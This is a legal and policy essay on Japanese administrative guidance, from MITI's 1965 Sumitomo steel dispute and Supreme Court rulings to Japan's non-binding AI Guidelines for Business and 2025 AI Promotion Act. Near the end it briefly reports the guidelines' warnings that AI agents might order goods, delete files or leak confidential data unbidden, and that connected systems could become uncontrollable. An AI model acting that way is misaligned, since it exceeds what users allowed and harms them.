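# Japanese administrative guidance (gyōsei shidō) and the governance of AI in Japan

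## What administrative guidance is and how it worked

Administrative guidance (*gyōsei shidō*) is a request, recommendation or advice by which a Japanese authority asks particular people or companies to do or refrain from doing something, without any legal power to compel them. Ministries relied on it heavily in the decades after the Second World War. The best-known user was the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI, 1949–2001), which used it to steer output and prices in industries such as steel and oil. MITI's successor, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), now helps make Japan's AI policy, which includes non-binding guidelines for AI companies and, since May 2025, an AI Promotion Act without penalties. Observers often trace this policy back to administrative guidance. How far the comparison holds depends on the legal status of guidance and on why companies would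 follow requests they were free to refuse.

### The legal definition

Administrative guidance had no general definition in statute until Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed one in 1993. Article 2 of Japanese Law Translation's *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993) defines it as guidance, recommendations, advice or other acts by which an administrative organ tries to get specified persons to do, or not do, certain things. The organ must be pursuing an administrative aim within its own duties, and the guidance must not be a "disposition", the Act's term for an exercise of public authority, such as refusing a licence.

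Guidance addresses specified persons, so a document that sets out good practice for a whole industry is soft law (rules that carry no legal sanction) but not yet guidance in the strict sense. It becomes guidance when an official asks a particular firm to follow it. The matter must also fall within the authority's remit, but this requirement is easy to meet. A ministry needs only the general law that assigns it the subject, not a statute that authorises the particular request, which is much of the reason guidance was so convenient. Because guidance is not a disposition, the recipient acquires no new duty and commits no offence by ignoring it.

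Kato Seminar's *行政指導* (2021), a course text for the bar examination, follows the usual division of guidance into three types by function. Regulatory guidance restrains the recipient, as when a ministry asks a steelmaker to produce less. Supportive guidance offers information or help, as when an agricultural office advises a farmer on a new crop. In mediating guidance, an authority intervenes in a dispute between private parties, as when it asks a developer to talk to neighbours whose sunlight a new building would block. Kato Seminar considers regulatory guidance the most troubling because it disadvantages the recipient and is therefore hard to reconcile with the principle that administration must rest on law.

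### Sumitomo Metal, 1965

The standard example of regulatory guidance with real force behind it is MITI's dispute with the steelmaker Sumitomo Metal Industries. During the 1965 recession, Japanese steel companies were making more than they could sell. MITI asked the large producers to cut crude steel output by about 10 per cent and calculated each company's quota from its past production. The other large firms complied, but in November Sumitomo's president, Hyūga Hōsai, announced that his company would not.

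Sumitomo had met its export target, and Hyūga wanted exports left out of the quota. He also objected to the use of past market shares, which favoured the established leaders, Yawata and Fuji, over a fast-growing company like Sumitomo.

MITI replied through its most senior career official, the vice-minister Sahashi Shigeru. Japanese steelmakers imported much of the coking coal their blast furnaces needed, and MITI controlled those imports under a 1949 trade ordinance. Sahashi warned that if Sumitomo ignored its quota, MITI would let it import only enough coal to make the quota. The coal supply would then physically limit Sumitomo to its "voluntary" quota. Sumitomo gave way around the turn of the year and accepted the cut.

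The coal allocation was a lever, meaning something a firm needs from the state that gives weight to an informal request. MITI had legal power over imports but no comparable power over steel output, so it proposed to use its control of imports to get what it could not order on output. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson, who retold the episode in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), counted this capacity to retaliate among the reasons firms complied. Sumitomo did not go to court, so no judge ruled on whether the threat was lawful. Courts set limits on administrative guidance later, in cases involving other industries and city governments.

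### The oil cartels: compliance as a defence

When a ministry asks every large producer to cut output together, as MITI asked the steelmakers, the result looks very like a cartel. Japan had an Antimonopoly Law, a product of the American-led Occupation, and a Fair Trade Commission to enforce it. But according to *Fair Trade Commission vs. MITI*, a law journal article on the conflict between the two bodies, cartels became widely legal or at least tolerated after the Occupation ended in 1952. This happened through amendments to the law, special statutes and administrative guidance.

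The conflict came to trial in two criminal cases from the oil industry, which the Tokyo High Court decided on the same day in September 1980. Both judgments are published on the Courts of Japan site. One case concerned limits on production that the industry's federation had set for its members. The judges reviewed a decade of output adjustment from 1962, including a period when MITI did the adjusting itself. They found the federation's limits illegal but acquitted the defendants because MITI's involvement had given them some reason to believe they were acting lawfully. The other case concerned price-fixing by oil companies. The judges again took account of official intervention, this time in prices, but they convicted the defendants.

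A separate case concerned whether later guidance could end an earlier price agreement. On 22 February 1971 the federation's sales committee, made up of directors from the member companies, met to decide how far to raise the price of each product. The companies' crude oil had gone up by the equivalent of 1,113 yen per kilolitre of product. MITI then issued guidance on prices. The federation argued before the Supreme Court of Japan that this guidance had ended its decision, because each company could now set its price freely within MITI's limits. The Court dismissed the appeal in 1982, holding that the restraint on competition remained unless the federation had clearly revoked its decision.

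The Supreme Court of Japan decided the price-fixing case in 1984, acquitting two companies and one individual and dismissing the other appeals. The court held that MITI could lawfully guide prices without a specific statutory basis if circumstances called for it, the method was socially acceptable and the guidance did not conflict in substance with the ultimate aims of antitrust law. Companies that only cooperated with such guidance did nothing unlawful, even if their conduct formally resembled a cartel. The convicted companies had gone further by agreeing among themselves on the price increases they would ask MITI to accept.

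The defence survived in a narrow form. The rulings slightly changed the choice facing a company in Sumitomo's position, because going along with a collective cut now carried its own legal risk, which the ministry's request might not remove.

### Shinagawa, 1985: the right to say no

The companies in the oil cases had complied with the guidance. Disputes over blocks of flats, where local governments gave the guidance, made it clearer what an authority might do to a company that refused.

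On 28 October 1972 a developer in Tokyo applied for confirmation that a planned building of nine storeys and a basement met the building code. The Supreme Court of Japan explained in its judgment on the case that the law gave the building official 21 days to answer and essentially no discretion to refuse a plan that met the code. In December neighbours protested about lost sunlight and wind, and Tokyo's staff asked the developer to settle with them. The developer met the neighbours more than ten times. The official finished checking the plan on 26 December and found that it complied, but withheld confirmation.

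In February 1973 Tokyo announced new height rules, due to take effect on 19 April, and decided to ask even existing applicants to redesign their buildings to fit. It also decided not to confirm any building plans until the builders had settled with their neighbours. The developer could now lose its whole design if it waited. On 1 March it filed a complaint with Tokyo's building review board, demanding an answer. It paid the neighbours to settle on 30 March and received its confirmation on 2 April. It then sued for the interest and extra building costs caused by the delay.

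The Supreme Court ruled in July 1985 that an official may hold back a confirmation for a reasonable time, to see whether talks succeed, while the builder is voluntarily following guidance. Once the builder has sincerely and clearly declared that it will no longer cooperate on those terms, further delay is unlawful. The Court allowed an exception for special circumstances in which, after weighing the builder's loss against the public need, the refusal would offend society's sense of justice. It found no such circumstances here and treated the complaint of 1 March as a clear refusal. Tokyo therefore owed damages for about a month's delay, but not for the nine weeks before that.

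Scholars have criticized the ruling as vague and lenient. Sato and Fujii, in *Administrative Law*, a review of the case law of 1985 and 1986, welcomed the limit but thought that the exception rested on a vague idea of social justice. Yamamoto (山本), in *行政指導の違法性に関する一考察*, a later study of this case and the Musashino case, objects that the official had a plain duty to confirm a plan that met the code, and that a request to the builder cannot make an unlawful delay lawful. Yamamoto's reading of the building code is persuasive. The Court did not treat talks with the neighbours as consent to the delay, but the result was much the same for a builder who kept talking to stay on good terms with the city.

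### Musashino, 1993: payments under pressure

The Shinagawa test protects a company that refuses openly. Many companies never refuse openly because they can foresee the consequences. The city of Musashino, in western Tokyo, had built a system that relied on companies expecting those consequences.

New flats had strained the city's schools and budget, and in 1971 the city adopted guidelines for developers. Those planning 15 or more homes were to provide land for schools or help pay for it, and to contribute to the school buildings. For projects of 15 to 113 homes, the city set the sum at 544,000 yen per home and called it a donation. The city also warned in the guidelines that it might withhold water and sewerage from developers who did not comply, and by Yamamoto's account nearly all complied.

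One construction company resisted. In 1975 the city refused to fit a water meter on its site, and a court ordered the city to supply water. The company still promised in the settlement to donate the full amount. When it built again in 1977 without following the guidelines, the city again refused to supply water, including to the people who had moved in. Prosecutors charged the mayor under the Water Supply Act, and a court convicted him.

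The case that reached the Supreme Court began in the same year. A landowner planning a three-storey block of rental flats learned that he owed a donation of 15,232,000 yen, which corresponds to 28 homes at the city's rate. He was already giving land for a road and lending the city land for a park. He asked for a reduction or more time, but the staff told him there was no precedent for either. His architect warned him he would get no water without the donation. He paid in November 1977 and later sued to get the money back.

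Two lower courts rejected his claim. The appeal judges noted that he had not objected strongly at the time and concluded that he had more or less accepted the payment. In February 1993 the Supreme Court disagreed. It held that a city may ask for donations as long as they are voluntary. Musashino had backed its request with a sanction that the law did not allow and that would have made the flats unusable, so anyone who wanted to build had to pay. The Court found that this was de facto compulsion and an unlawful exercise of public authority, however much residents supported the guidelines. It sent the question of damages back to the lower court, where the city settled by paying the landowner the amount he had donated.

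This ruling goes beyond Shinagawa, because the landowner had never clearly refused. The judges looked at the wording of the guidelines and at how the city had applied them. Yamamoto disagrees with the result. He argues that guidance is only advice, and that the landowner should have refused to pay and sued if the city retaliated. But the city's record is evidence against that remedy, since the construction company sued, won its water supply, and still paid.

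### The Administrative Procedure Act

The Diet passed the Administrative Procedure Act in November 1993, nine months after the Musashino ruling, and gave guidance its own chapter. Under Article 32, the chapter's central rule, officials must bear in mind that guidance depends solely on the recipient's voluntary cooperation, and they must not treat anyone unfavourably for failing to follow it.

Articles 33 and 34 cover officials who also have power over permits. Under Article 33, once an applicant has said it will not comply with a request to withdraw or change its application, officials may not continue the guidance in a way that obstructs the applicant's rights. This is close to the Shinagawa rule, but Article 33 has no exception for special circumstances. Under Article 34, an official who cannot use a licensing power, or does not intend to, may not make a point of mentioning it to force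 compliance.

The articles that follow make guidance more visible:

- Article 35 obliges officials to tell the recipient the purpose and content of the guidance and who is responsible for it, and normally to put this in writing if the recipient asks. If they mention a power over permits, they must also cite the provision, its conditions and the reasons why the case meets them.
- Article 36 covers guidance to several recipients for a common aim. The authority must normally draw up the shared criteria in advance and publish them.
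- Article 36-2, a later addition, allows a recipient to ask the authority to stop guidance that does not meet the conditions of the law behind it. The right is narrow. It applies only where a statute provides for the guidance and the guidance seeks to correct a breach of law.

Under Article 3, the chapter does not apply to guidance given by local governments, which is odd because the Shinagawa and Musashino cases both concerned local governments. Yamamoto remarks that refusing water as Musashino did would today plainly violate Article 32, but strictly that is true only of a national ministry. A city would be bound by its own ordinances and the case law. Article 3 also excludes guidance whose direct purpose is to collect information that an authority needs for its duties. This could matter for Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, under which the state gathers information about AI and gives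 guidance and advice.

Under these rules, MITI's 1965 threat would be hard to defend. Cutting Sumitomo's coal because it had exceeded a voluntary quota would be unfavourable treatment for not complying, which Article 32 forbids. Even the warning would probably be unlawful under the reasoning of the Musashino ruling, because it would pressure the company with a sanction that the law does not permit. Because the ministry mentioned its power over imports, it might also have to show under Article 35 that it met the conditions for using that power, which a dispute about steel output would be unlikely to satisfy.

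Enforcement is weaker than the rules suggest. The chapter on guidance sets no penalty for officials who break its rules, so a company has to complain about or sue a ministry, often one that it will need again the following year. The company also has to show that it was treated badly because it refused. Sahashi made this easy to prove by announcing the link between the quota and the coal. But if an official rejects a later application on some other plausible ground, the company may suspect retaliation and be unable to prove it.

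## Why companies complied: Johnson and his critics

A company may follow a request that it is free to refuse because it fears retaliation, hopes for a favour later, or profits from a limit that also binds its competitors. Scholars have disagreed since the 1980s about which of these reasons mattered in Japan, and some doubt that companies complied as often as MITI's reputation suggests.

### The developmental state

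Johnson (1982) did more than anyone to make that reputation with *MITI and the Japanese Miracle*. To explain how Japan's economy had grown 55-fold between 1946 and 1976, he distinguished two kinds of state. A regulatory state, such as the United States, sets the rules of competition and leaves the results to the market. A developmental state decides which industries the country should have and steers companies towards them. He classed Japan as a developmental state in which MITI, whose responsibilities ranged from bicycle racing to electricity prices, did most of the steering.

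Until the mid-1960s MITI had strong legal tools. Japan was short of foreign currency, and the government rationed it through a special budget until 1964. Johnson considers these currency allocations MITI's decisive tool. Under a 1950 law on foreign capital, companies also needed approval to import foreign technology. Trade liberalisation removed most of the control over currency, and Japan's gradual opening to foreign capital weakened the control over technology imports. In 1962 and 1963 MITI sought new powers through a bill to promote designated industries, but it failed. Amaya Naohiro, a MITI official, later concluded that the bill's fatal flaw was to spell out what people had long accepted as implicit. MITI then had to use guidance for more of what it had done through statutory controls.

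The government seldom gave companies orders. Johnson thought they followed its signals because doing so brought easier access to capital, tax breaks, and approval for technology imports and joint ventures. Access to capital mattered most to companies that relied on borrowing. In 1972 Japanese companies' own capital was about 16 per cent of their total capital, against about 66 per cent before the war. They borrowed from large banks, which depended on the Bank of Japan, which in practice answered to the Ministry of Finance. A company could still decline to cooperate. Sony and Honda succeeded without strong government ties, but Johnson found few other large companies that had.

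Johnson also saw drawbacks. Officials kept pushing for growth long after serious pollution had become common knowledge. When events upset the shared goal, as the 1973 oil crisis did, policy drifted and nobody took responsibility for failures. He accepted that industrial policy could lead to red tape, oligopoly and corruption, and that he could not prove any given industry would have failed to grow without it. Whether companies complied is a separate question from whether the policy worked. Shimamoto (2021), in *Unintended consequences of industrial policy*, compares aircraft, petrochemicals and mainframe computers and finds that government support had very different effects in each.

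### Weak powers of enforcement

The legal scholar John Haley started from how little Japanese officials could do to people who broke even binding rules. In *Sheathing the Sword of Justice in Japan* (1982), he argued that no industrial nation had weaker formal law enforcement. An American judge can fine or jail someone for contempt until they obey a court order. Japanese and German judges had no such power, but German judges could enforce an injunction with a fine of up to 500,000 marks or up to two years' confinement.

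Japanese officials once had an extensive set of sanctions of their own, but the postwar reformers repealed them in 1947 without providing an effective substitute. That left criminal prosecution, which prosecutors rarely used against companies. In more than thirty years of antitrust enforcement, they brought six criminal cases, three of them in 1949. Haley also repeats a story from a Tokyo lawyer whose father, a psychiatrist, was busiest at tax audit time. The father treated tax collectors then, because some small firms and their associations physically blocked auditors from entering.

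If binding orders are this hard to enforce, a ministry needs consent whether it issues an order or makes a request, so it gives up less than it seems to by choosing the request. Haley developed this argument in *Authority without Power* (1991), where he held that the Japanese state had much authority but little power to coerce. Officials therefore had to bargain over policy with the companies that would carry it out, and relied on pressure from within the industry to hold companies to the result. David T. Johnson, who reviewed the book in *Authority with Power*, adds that by Haley's argument, control passes from officials to whoever can use these informal pressures.

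On this reading, a high rate of compliance may only mean that MITI asked for what companies would accept. The argument is weaker for the years before 1964, when MITI could withhold foreign currency without a judge or a prosecutor, than for the later period, when it had fewer things to withhold.

According to Haley's *A Response to Johnson*, David Johnson's main objection was that the book exaggerated how distinctive Japanese law was. Frank Upham, another legal scholar, gives the objection some support. He thinks that officials everywhere prefer informal methods, and that Japan differed in how far its officials left policy to the industries.

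### Policy out of court

In his 1987 book, *Law and Social Change in Postwar Japan*, Upham argued that informality served officials well. Japanese courts reviewed only official acts that directly created or limited someone's rights and duties. A request did neither, so most industrial policy stayed out of court. He also thought a company that reached a judge would probably lose, because the trade statutes gave MITI wide discretion.

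Upham (1996), in *Privatized Regulation*, shifted the emphasis from officials to industries. He found that ministries often let companies settle a policy among themselves and stepped in only where the companies could not enforce it. In the 1980s, for example, cheap imports threatened a cartel run by Japanese cement makers. The industry sent people to follow trucks carrying foreign cement and threatened concrete companies that bought it, while officials used product-testing rules to slow the imports. In 1984 South Korean and Taiwanese producers together won only 0.3 per cent of the market. Japanese producers had good reason to cooperate, since the cartel kept their prices high.

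Upham also studied people who refused. Satō Taiji owned Lions Oil, a chain of petrol stations, and wanted to import petrol, which cost less abroad than from Japanese refiners. The law required him only to notify MITI. He did so on 3 December 1984, and when an official objected that imports would undermine national policy, he answered that he had a legal right to register. A tanker brought 3,000 kilolitres into Kobe on 28 December. On 4 January his bank cut off his credit, apparently because the Ministry of Finance had issued guidance not to lend to companies that went against national policy. Satō could no longer pay the customs duty, which was due in three days. He signed a promise to import no more petrol, and a large refiner bought the cargo, labelled as naphtha.

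A court would probably not have helped him. MITI had not refused him anything, so he had no official decision to challenge. He could have sued for damages, but Upham expects that he would have struggled to show that the advice to the bank was illegal, that it had caused the bank's decision when the bank was free to decide for itself, and that he had lost money, since he did sell the cargo. Another importer with foreign credit could still have tried the same thing, so MITI and the refiners sought firmer protection, and in 1985 the Diet passed a law that required a permit to import petrol.

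Tokyo Steel Manufacturing, which made steel from scrap in electric furnaces, defied MITI more successfully. For about thirty years it resisted attempts by MITI and the large steelmakers to organise its part of the industry. It had no debt and used the newest technology, and at one point it cut its prices while MITI was trying to raise them. It also benefited when the Fair Trade Commission and leaders of the construction industry, which bought steel, opposed giving MITI the legal power to enforce the cartel. But by the late 1980s Tokyo Steel was the only independent producer still holding out. The other small mills had merged with or tied themselves to the large steelmakers.

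Upham argues that city governments such as Musashino failed to control developers partly because complying brought developers no reward. A city could not offer a builder a profitable cartel, and a builder could treat a dispute as a one-off. He concludes that without such incentives, Japanese guidance may be no stronger than informal guidance in the United States. Yet academics who studied land use told him that most developers still complied after the courts had ruled against the cities, perhaps because paying was cheaper than fighting.

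### How much could MITI steer?

The economist Yoshiro Miwa and the legal scholar J. Mark Ramseyer went further and denied that there was much compliance to explain. In *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?* (2002), they argue that Japanese voters chose politicians who favoured markets, and that these politicians seldom gave officials the means to change what companies produced or invested. Miwa and Ramseyer assume that few companies would follow an unprofitable request without a subsidy or a penalty, and they find little of either.

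Their evidence contradicts Johnson on subsidies. They hold that banks lent at market rates, so MITI had no rationed credit to hand out. The government's development bank did make cheap loans, but more than a third of its lending in the 1960s went to ocean shipping. Even a shipping company could do without these loans. Sanko Steamship stopped taking them in the mid-1950s to avoid their conditions. Between 1964 and 1973 its market value rose from 3.6 billion to 514 billion yen, and through the mid-1970s it grew faster than any other company in the industry.

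On penalties, they argue that MITI's control over imports was shrinking well before 1965. The share of imports free of restrictions rose from 44 per cent in 1960 to 92 per cent in 1963. Some companies had also evaded earlier controls. In the 1950s companies could legally spin cotton only on spindles registered with the government, but hundreds of small firms ignored the rule, and by 1961 they were making nearly 15 per cent of the industry's output. When the oil refiner Idemitsu rejected its industry's production limits in the mid-1960s, MITI pleaded with it but made no threats, and gave up the limits in 1966.

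Miwa and Ramseyer also dispute the usual account of the Sumitomo Metal case, in which the company eventually gives in. Using newspapers from the time, they show that Sumitomo had two months' coal in reserve. Even if MITI allowed it only enough coal to fill its quota, the reserve would have let it exceed that quota by 10 per cent for about twenty months. In the last quarter of 1965 it went over its quota by 88,000 tons, of which it exported 55,000. MITI and the industry agreed in January to ignore the exports and deducted only the other 33,000 tons from its next quota. The following August Sumitomo announced that it would not accept limits beyond September, and MITI dropped them within days.

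This evidence makes the Sumitomo case weaker proof of MITI's power, but the January settlement looks more like a compromise than the clear win they describe. Sumitomo got its way on exports but accepted a deduction for the rest. MITI did not plainly back down over coal either, because it allocated Sumitomo only the amount needed for its quota, as it had threatened to do.

The paper also overstates how far the courts restrained MITI. Miwa and Ramseyer read the oil cartel rulings to mean that following MITI's informal instructions was a crime, but the Supreme Court left companies free to cooperate with lawful guidance. A court did restrain MITI in 1969, when the Tokyo District Court found that it had illegally refused an export licence for industrial equipment bound for trade fairs in China. MITI had refused the licence to respect a Western embargo, and the court held that the trade statute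 did not allow refusal on that ground.

The accounts agree more on other points than the tone of the debate suggests. Miwa and Ramseyer report that the steelmakers agreed on the 1965 cuts themselves and then went to MITI for support. Upham found much the same pattern in the cement industry. Miwa and Ramseyer also credit Haley with the point that MITI acted informally because it had no choice.

Miwa and Ramseyer disagree with Upham mainly about the courts. They say a company can ignore a request and wait for the ministry to take a formal step that a judge can review. This works when officials have to act against the company directly, as Musashino did when it refused to supply water. But it did not help Satō, because the pressure came through his bank, where even the later statutory ban on retaliation would be hard to apply.

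No one has counted how often companies complied. Newspapers covered Sumitomo's defiance for weeks, but companies that quietly adjusted their plans left little record. The companies known to have refused also tended to have unusual advantages, such as a coal reserve or no debt. Their success shows that refusal was possible, but it is weak evidence about whether an ordinary company could have refused.

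### The appeal to culture

A popular explanation is that Japanese companies follow guidance because their culture values harmony and respect for authority. Miwa and Ramseyer quote economists who have believed this, including Paul Krugman on Japanese firms' "habits of deference to central authority" and two others who wrote in the early 1970s that no Japanese would dare ask a MITI official about the legal basis for an instruction. But only a few years earlier, Sumitomo had challenged MITI in the national press over its right to instruct the company.

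Johnson objected that the explanation discourages research into why people cooperate when they do. He reckoned that the Japanese had not cooperated for almost half of the period from 1925 to 1975, and that the government had often engineered the cooperation that did occur. South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore were by then matching Japan's growth, so a uniquely Japanese trait could hardly be the cause. Upham adds that talk of harmony often hid self-interest. The ideal of harmony (*wa*) came into general use only in the twentieth century, as a way to build national unity, although people trace it to a seventh-century prince.

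Haley comes closest to a cultural view, because he argues in *Authority without Power* that enforcement depends largely on custom and consensus. But he attributes their importance to weak legal sanctions, which lawmakers could strengthen.

The main problem with the cultural explanation is that compliance varied so much among companies that shared a culture. Tokyo Steel held out while its neighbours joined the large steelmakers, and the difference in their debts explains more than any difference in values. Culture may still affect how much a company minds a bad reputation. Johnson allowed for such an influence, but only for behaviour that simpler explanations had failed to explain.

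### Conditions for compliance

Taken together, these accounts suggest that companies are more likely to comply under four conditions:

- The ministry has a lever, and using it would really hurt. This is central for Johnson, and Miwa and Ramseyer accept the logic but think that effective levers were rare.
- The company will deal with the ministry again. Upham stresses that a national ministry has many chances to punish a national company, and can ask other ministries to help.
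- The company gains if everyone complies, as the cement makers did. Haley's bargaining has a similar effect, because companies can reshape a request until it suits them.
- The company has no easy way out. Satō depended on a Japanese bank, and a foreign lender might have carried him through.

A foreign company that needs little from the ministry meets few of these conditions. Johnson would expect it to act independently, as Sony and Honda did. Haley would expect it to follow guidance it had helped to write, though it would probably care less than a domestic firm about disapproval from Japanese companies. Miwa and Ramseyer would expect it to do what it would have done without guidance. Upham would expect guidance to have no special force over it, but officials might still influence it through its Japanese banks, customers or partners.

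Foreign companies in his cases cooperated when they had something to lose or gain. The Singapore refiner that supplied Satō's first cargo refused him a second contract to protect its profitable naphtha business in Japan. South Korean cement makers sold in Japan at well above the world price after the Japanese industry approached them.

All of these authors would expect a foreign company to agree to a request that requires almost nothing of it, so such agreement cannot show which of them is right. A better test is a request that would cost the company money or delay a product, made by a ministry that has nothing the company needs.

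## Japan's AI guidelines and the 2025 Act: the case for non-binding rules

The Japanese government makes many requests of AI companies but gives them few orders. Most of the requests appear in the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries first published in April 2024. The AI Promotion Act of May 2025 added no penalties. Defenders of this approach argue that non-binding rules suit a fast-moving technology. They also argue that Japanese companies treat ministry guidelines almost as orders anyway, a claim long made about administrative guidance in other industries.

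### The AI Guidelines for Business

METI wrote the guidelines with the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which oversees telecommunications. In *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (2025), the legal scholar Kyoko Yoshinaga writes that the two ministries merged and updated three earlier documents to produce them: MIC's guidelines on AI research (2017) and AI use (2019), and METI's on corporate governance of AI (2022).

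The guidelines are for three kinds of business. A developer collects data, trains a model and builds a system around it. A provider puts the system into a product or service, and a business user works with that product or service. A company can have more than one role, such as when it trains an existing model further (fine-tuning) and sells a service based on it, which makes it both a developer and a provider.

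All three share ten principles: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. The main text covers what companies should aim for and why, while long appendices cover how, with separate advice for managers, developers, providers and users. Controllability, one of eight principles that Japan put to the G7 in 2016, is not among the ten. Yoshinaga suggests reviving it as AI systems become more autonomous.

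Companies involved with the most advanced systems face extra expectations, also voluntary, from the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched as chair of the G7 in 2023. The process produced guiding principles for everyone who works with AI and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and METI's *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), a set of slides on the latest revision, shows that the principles are in the part of the guidelines for all businesses and the code is in the part for developers. According to the AI Strategy Council's *中間とりまとめ* (2025), the interim report of a government panel, the main expectation is that companies identify and deal with risks and incidents during development and before and after release.

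The ministries revise the guidelines about once a year. They issued version 1.1 in March 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. Version 1.2 mainly adds material on AI agents, which sense their environment and act on their own towards a goal, and "physical AI", such as robots and self-driving vehicles. Japanese law firm Kitahama Partners' *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)* (2026) lists some of the new warnings, including that an agent might order goods or delete files when nobody wanted it to, or leak confidential data to an outside system. Under the guidelines, companies should therefore decide which actions are important enough to need human judgment.

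In their plan for the revision, the ministries also clarified that developers handle the training that makes a model's behaviour fit human intentions, while providers set up guardrails and safe prompts. They warned developers that the reasons a language model gives for a decision are merely plausible and do not explain how it reached the decision. The ministries were more cautious about "agentic AI", in which several agents work together, keeping it to footnotes and leaving fuller treatment to later years. According to Kitahama Partners, one of these footnotes raises the possibility that connected AI systems could become uncontrollable.

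### The AI Promotion Act

The Diet passed the Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. Most of its 28 articles concern the state. For example, they set up a headquarters of all cabinet ministers under the prime minister and require a national plan for AI. Three articles matter most to companies in the English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025).

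Under Article 7, anyone who develops, provides or uses AI in business must try to improve their business by using AI actively, and "must cooperate" with the AI measures of national and local government. One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a law firm newsletter, stresses that the duty to cooperate is worded more strongly than the duty to try. But the Act does not define cooperation or penalise a company that refuses it. The Act also has no express rule on foreign companies, though the responsible minister told the Diet in April 2025 that it would cover those doing AI business with people in Japan.

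Under Article 13, the state must write guidelines in line with international norms. The cabinet headquarters adopted them in December 2025. They are separate from the AI Guidelines for Business and more general. Under the new guidelines, businesses should involve senior managers in overseeing AI, be able to explain within reason where training data came from, develop ways to identify AI-generated content, plan for breakdowns, and consult the owners of data. Other parts are for the state, local governments and citizens. Officials spread the guidelines partly through industry bodies. In March 2026, for example, the Health Ministry asked the Japan Hospital Association to pass them on to its members.

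Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to supervision. The state is to gather information on AI at home and abroad, and to analyse cases in which AI used or developed for a wrongful purpose or in an inappropriate way has harmed citizens' rights. Based on the results, it is to give companies and others guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". One Asia Lawyers note that the Japanese wording requires the state to do this rather than merely allowing it. But the Act does not empower officials to demand documents, inspect premises, stop a release or impose a fine. The Diet committees that approved the bill also asked officials to protect trade secrets and avoid excessive burdens on companies.

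The Act's supplementary provisions require the government to review how the Act is working, in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to take any necessary measures, but they set no deadline for doing so. In July 2026 the cabinet promised to use Article 16 more nimbly and to keep the whole system, including the Act, under constant review.

### Whether the state can name offenders

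The Act contains no provision for publishing the names of companies that misuse AI, although commentators often say the government can do this. In a newsletter, One Asia Lawyers attributes the idea to press reports that officials were considering publication in some cases, but later lists publication among the legal risks that companies face.

Article 16 leaves some room for publication, because it allows the state to provide information and take other necessary measures. The AI Strategy Council wanted the government to investigate serious incidents and tell the public what it learned, and it would be hard to warn people about a dangerous service without identifying it. But naming a company because it ignored official advice would probably breach Article 32 of the Administrative Procedure Act, though the company would have to prove that this was the motive.

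### Guidelines for everyone and advice to one company

Guidelines and administrative guidance are legally different, though much of the commentary on Japan's AI policy treats them as the same thing. Administrative guidance in the statutory sense is a request to specified persons. The AI Guidelines for Business and the Article 13 guidelines are soft law, but they fall outside that definition because the former are for every company that develops, provides or uses AI, and the latter are for practically everyone in Japan.

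Advice to a single company under Article 16 of the 2025 Act can be administrative guidance. If officials ask a particular developer to fix a safety problem but have no power to compel it, their request qualifies, and the developer has the protections of the Administrative Procedure Act. If they ask several developers for the same thing, the AI Guidelines for Business could supply the common criteria that the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires. A company that only falls short of the general guidelines has not refused a request, because no official has asked it to do anything in particular.

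These protections would cover advice to change the product, but they may not cover a request for details of an incident, because the Act makes an exception for collecting information. Much of the work under Article 16 is collecting information, so the exception could apply to a lot of what officials do.

The duty to cooperate in Article 7 is harder to reconcile with non-binding guidance. If it obliged companies to follow Article 16 advice, as an official could claim, that advice would be an order, not guidance. It seems more likely that Article 7 gives officials a stronger argument when they ask for help, which is roughly what the AI Strategy Council had wanted. The council thought that the government could not find out what was happening in the industry unless companies in Japan and abroad cooperated, and that a statute would make it easier to ask them. Ministries could already give guidance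 within their own fields, so the Act mainly added a remit covering AI as a whole and a legal text to cite.

### Deliberate design

The AI Strategy Council made the fullest official case for this approach in its interim report of February 2025, which led to the Act. Its study group heard from 15 researchers, companies and other bodies, including Google, Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary and Meta.

The council accepted that penalties make rules more effective. But a rule with penalties can hold back the industry it covers, and it takes time to write because it has to define precisely what it forbids. Officials can revise guidelines quickly as the technology changes, though the council admitted that they might then have to rely on companies' voluntary efforts. It concluded that the law should regulate only where those efforts were unlikely to work.

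The council also believed that Japanese companies were unusually careful to obey the law, and saw this as a reason to avoid binding rules. A new statute might make companies so anxious to comply that they would hold back research and new services more than the law required. This argument hardly applies to foreign developers, which supply most of the generative AI that people in Japan use.

The council's other main point was that existing laws covered most harms. It matched 14 kinds of risk with the laws that might apply. People in Japan had already used AI to make sexual deepfakes of celebrities, write a computer virus and defraud victims with an invented female character, and the criminal law covered all three. Other matches were looser. The council listed only the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention for cases where a person becomes absorbed in conversations with an AI, loses hope and dies by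 suicide. It listed no existing law for the risk that people lose control of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do a wide range of tasks as well as a human).

Yoshinaga makes a similar case and calls the system a hybrid of soft and hard law. Her examples of hard law include registration and risk-management duties for high-speed trading firms, fairness rules for digital platforms, and conditions for self-driving cars. She also cites changes to copyright and privacy law, but these made it easier to train AI models.

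Existing law is a reasonable way to deal with harms that people commit with AI, such as fraud and defamation, because courts already know how to handle them. It is much less useful for dangers that come from what a model can do, because the developer makes the important choices before anyone has committed an offence, and often outside Japan. The council recognised the risk that AI could help people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks, but left it to the responsible ministries to consider further.

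Speed is a real but limited advantage of guidelines. Kitahama Partners date the wider adoption of AI agents to 2025, and the ministries added agents to the guidelines at the end of March 2026. That is faster than most legislation but still slow by the standards of AI. The public was also not convinced that existing law was enough. In an international survey that the council itself cited, only 13 per cent of Japanese respondents thought that current rules made AI safe to use, and 77 per cent thought that AI needed regulation.

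### Practical force

The council's test for when to legislate depends on whether companies cooperate voluntarily, and Yoshinaga is confident that they do. She argues that companies tend to follow government guidelines because they fear damage to their reputation, loss of government support or stricter rules later. The government also invites leading companies onto the commissions that write the guidelines, which makes it awkward for those companies to ignore them. She thinks even foreign companies could face operating restrictions or closer oversight if they did not comply.

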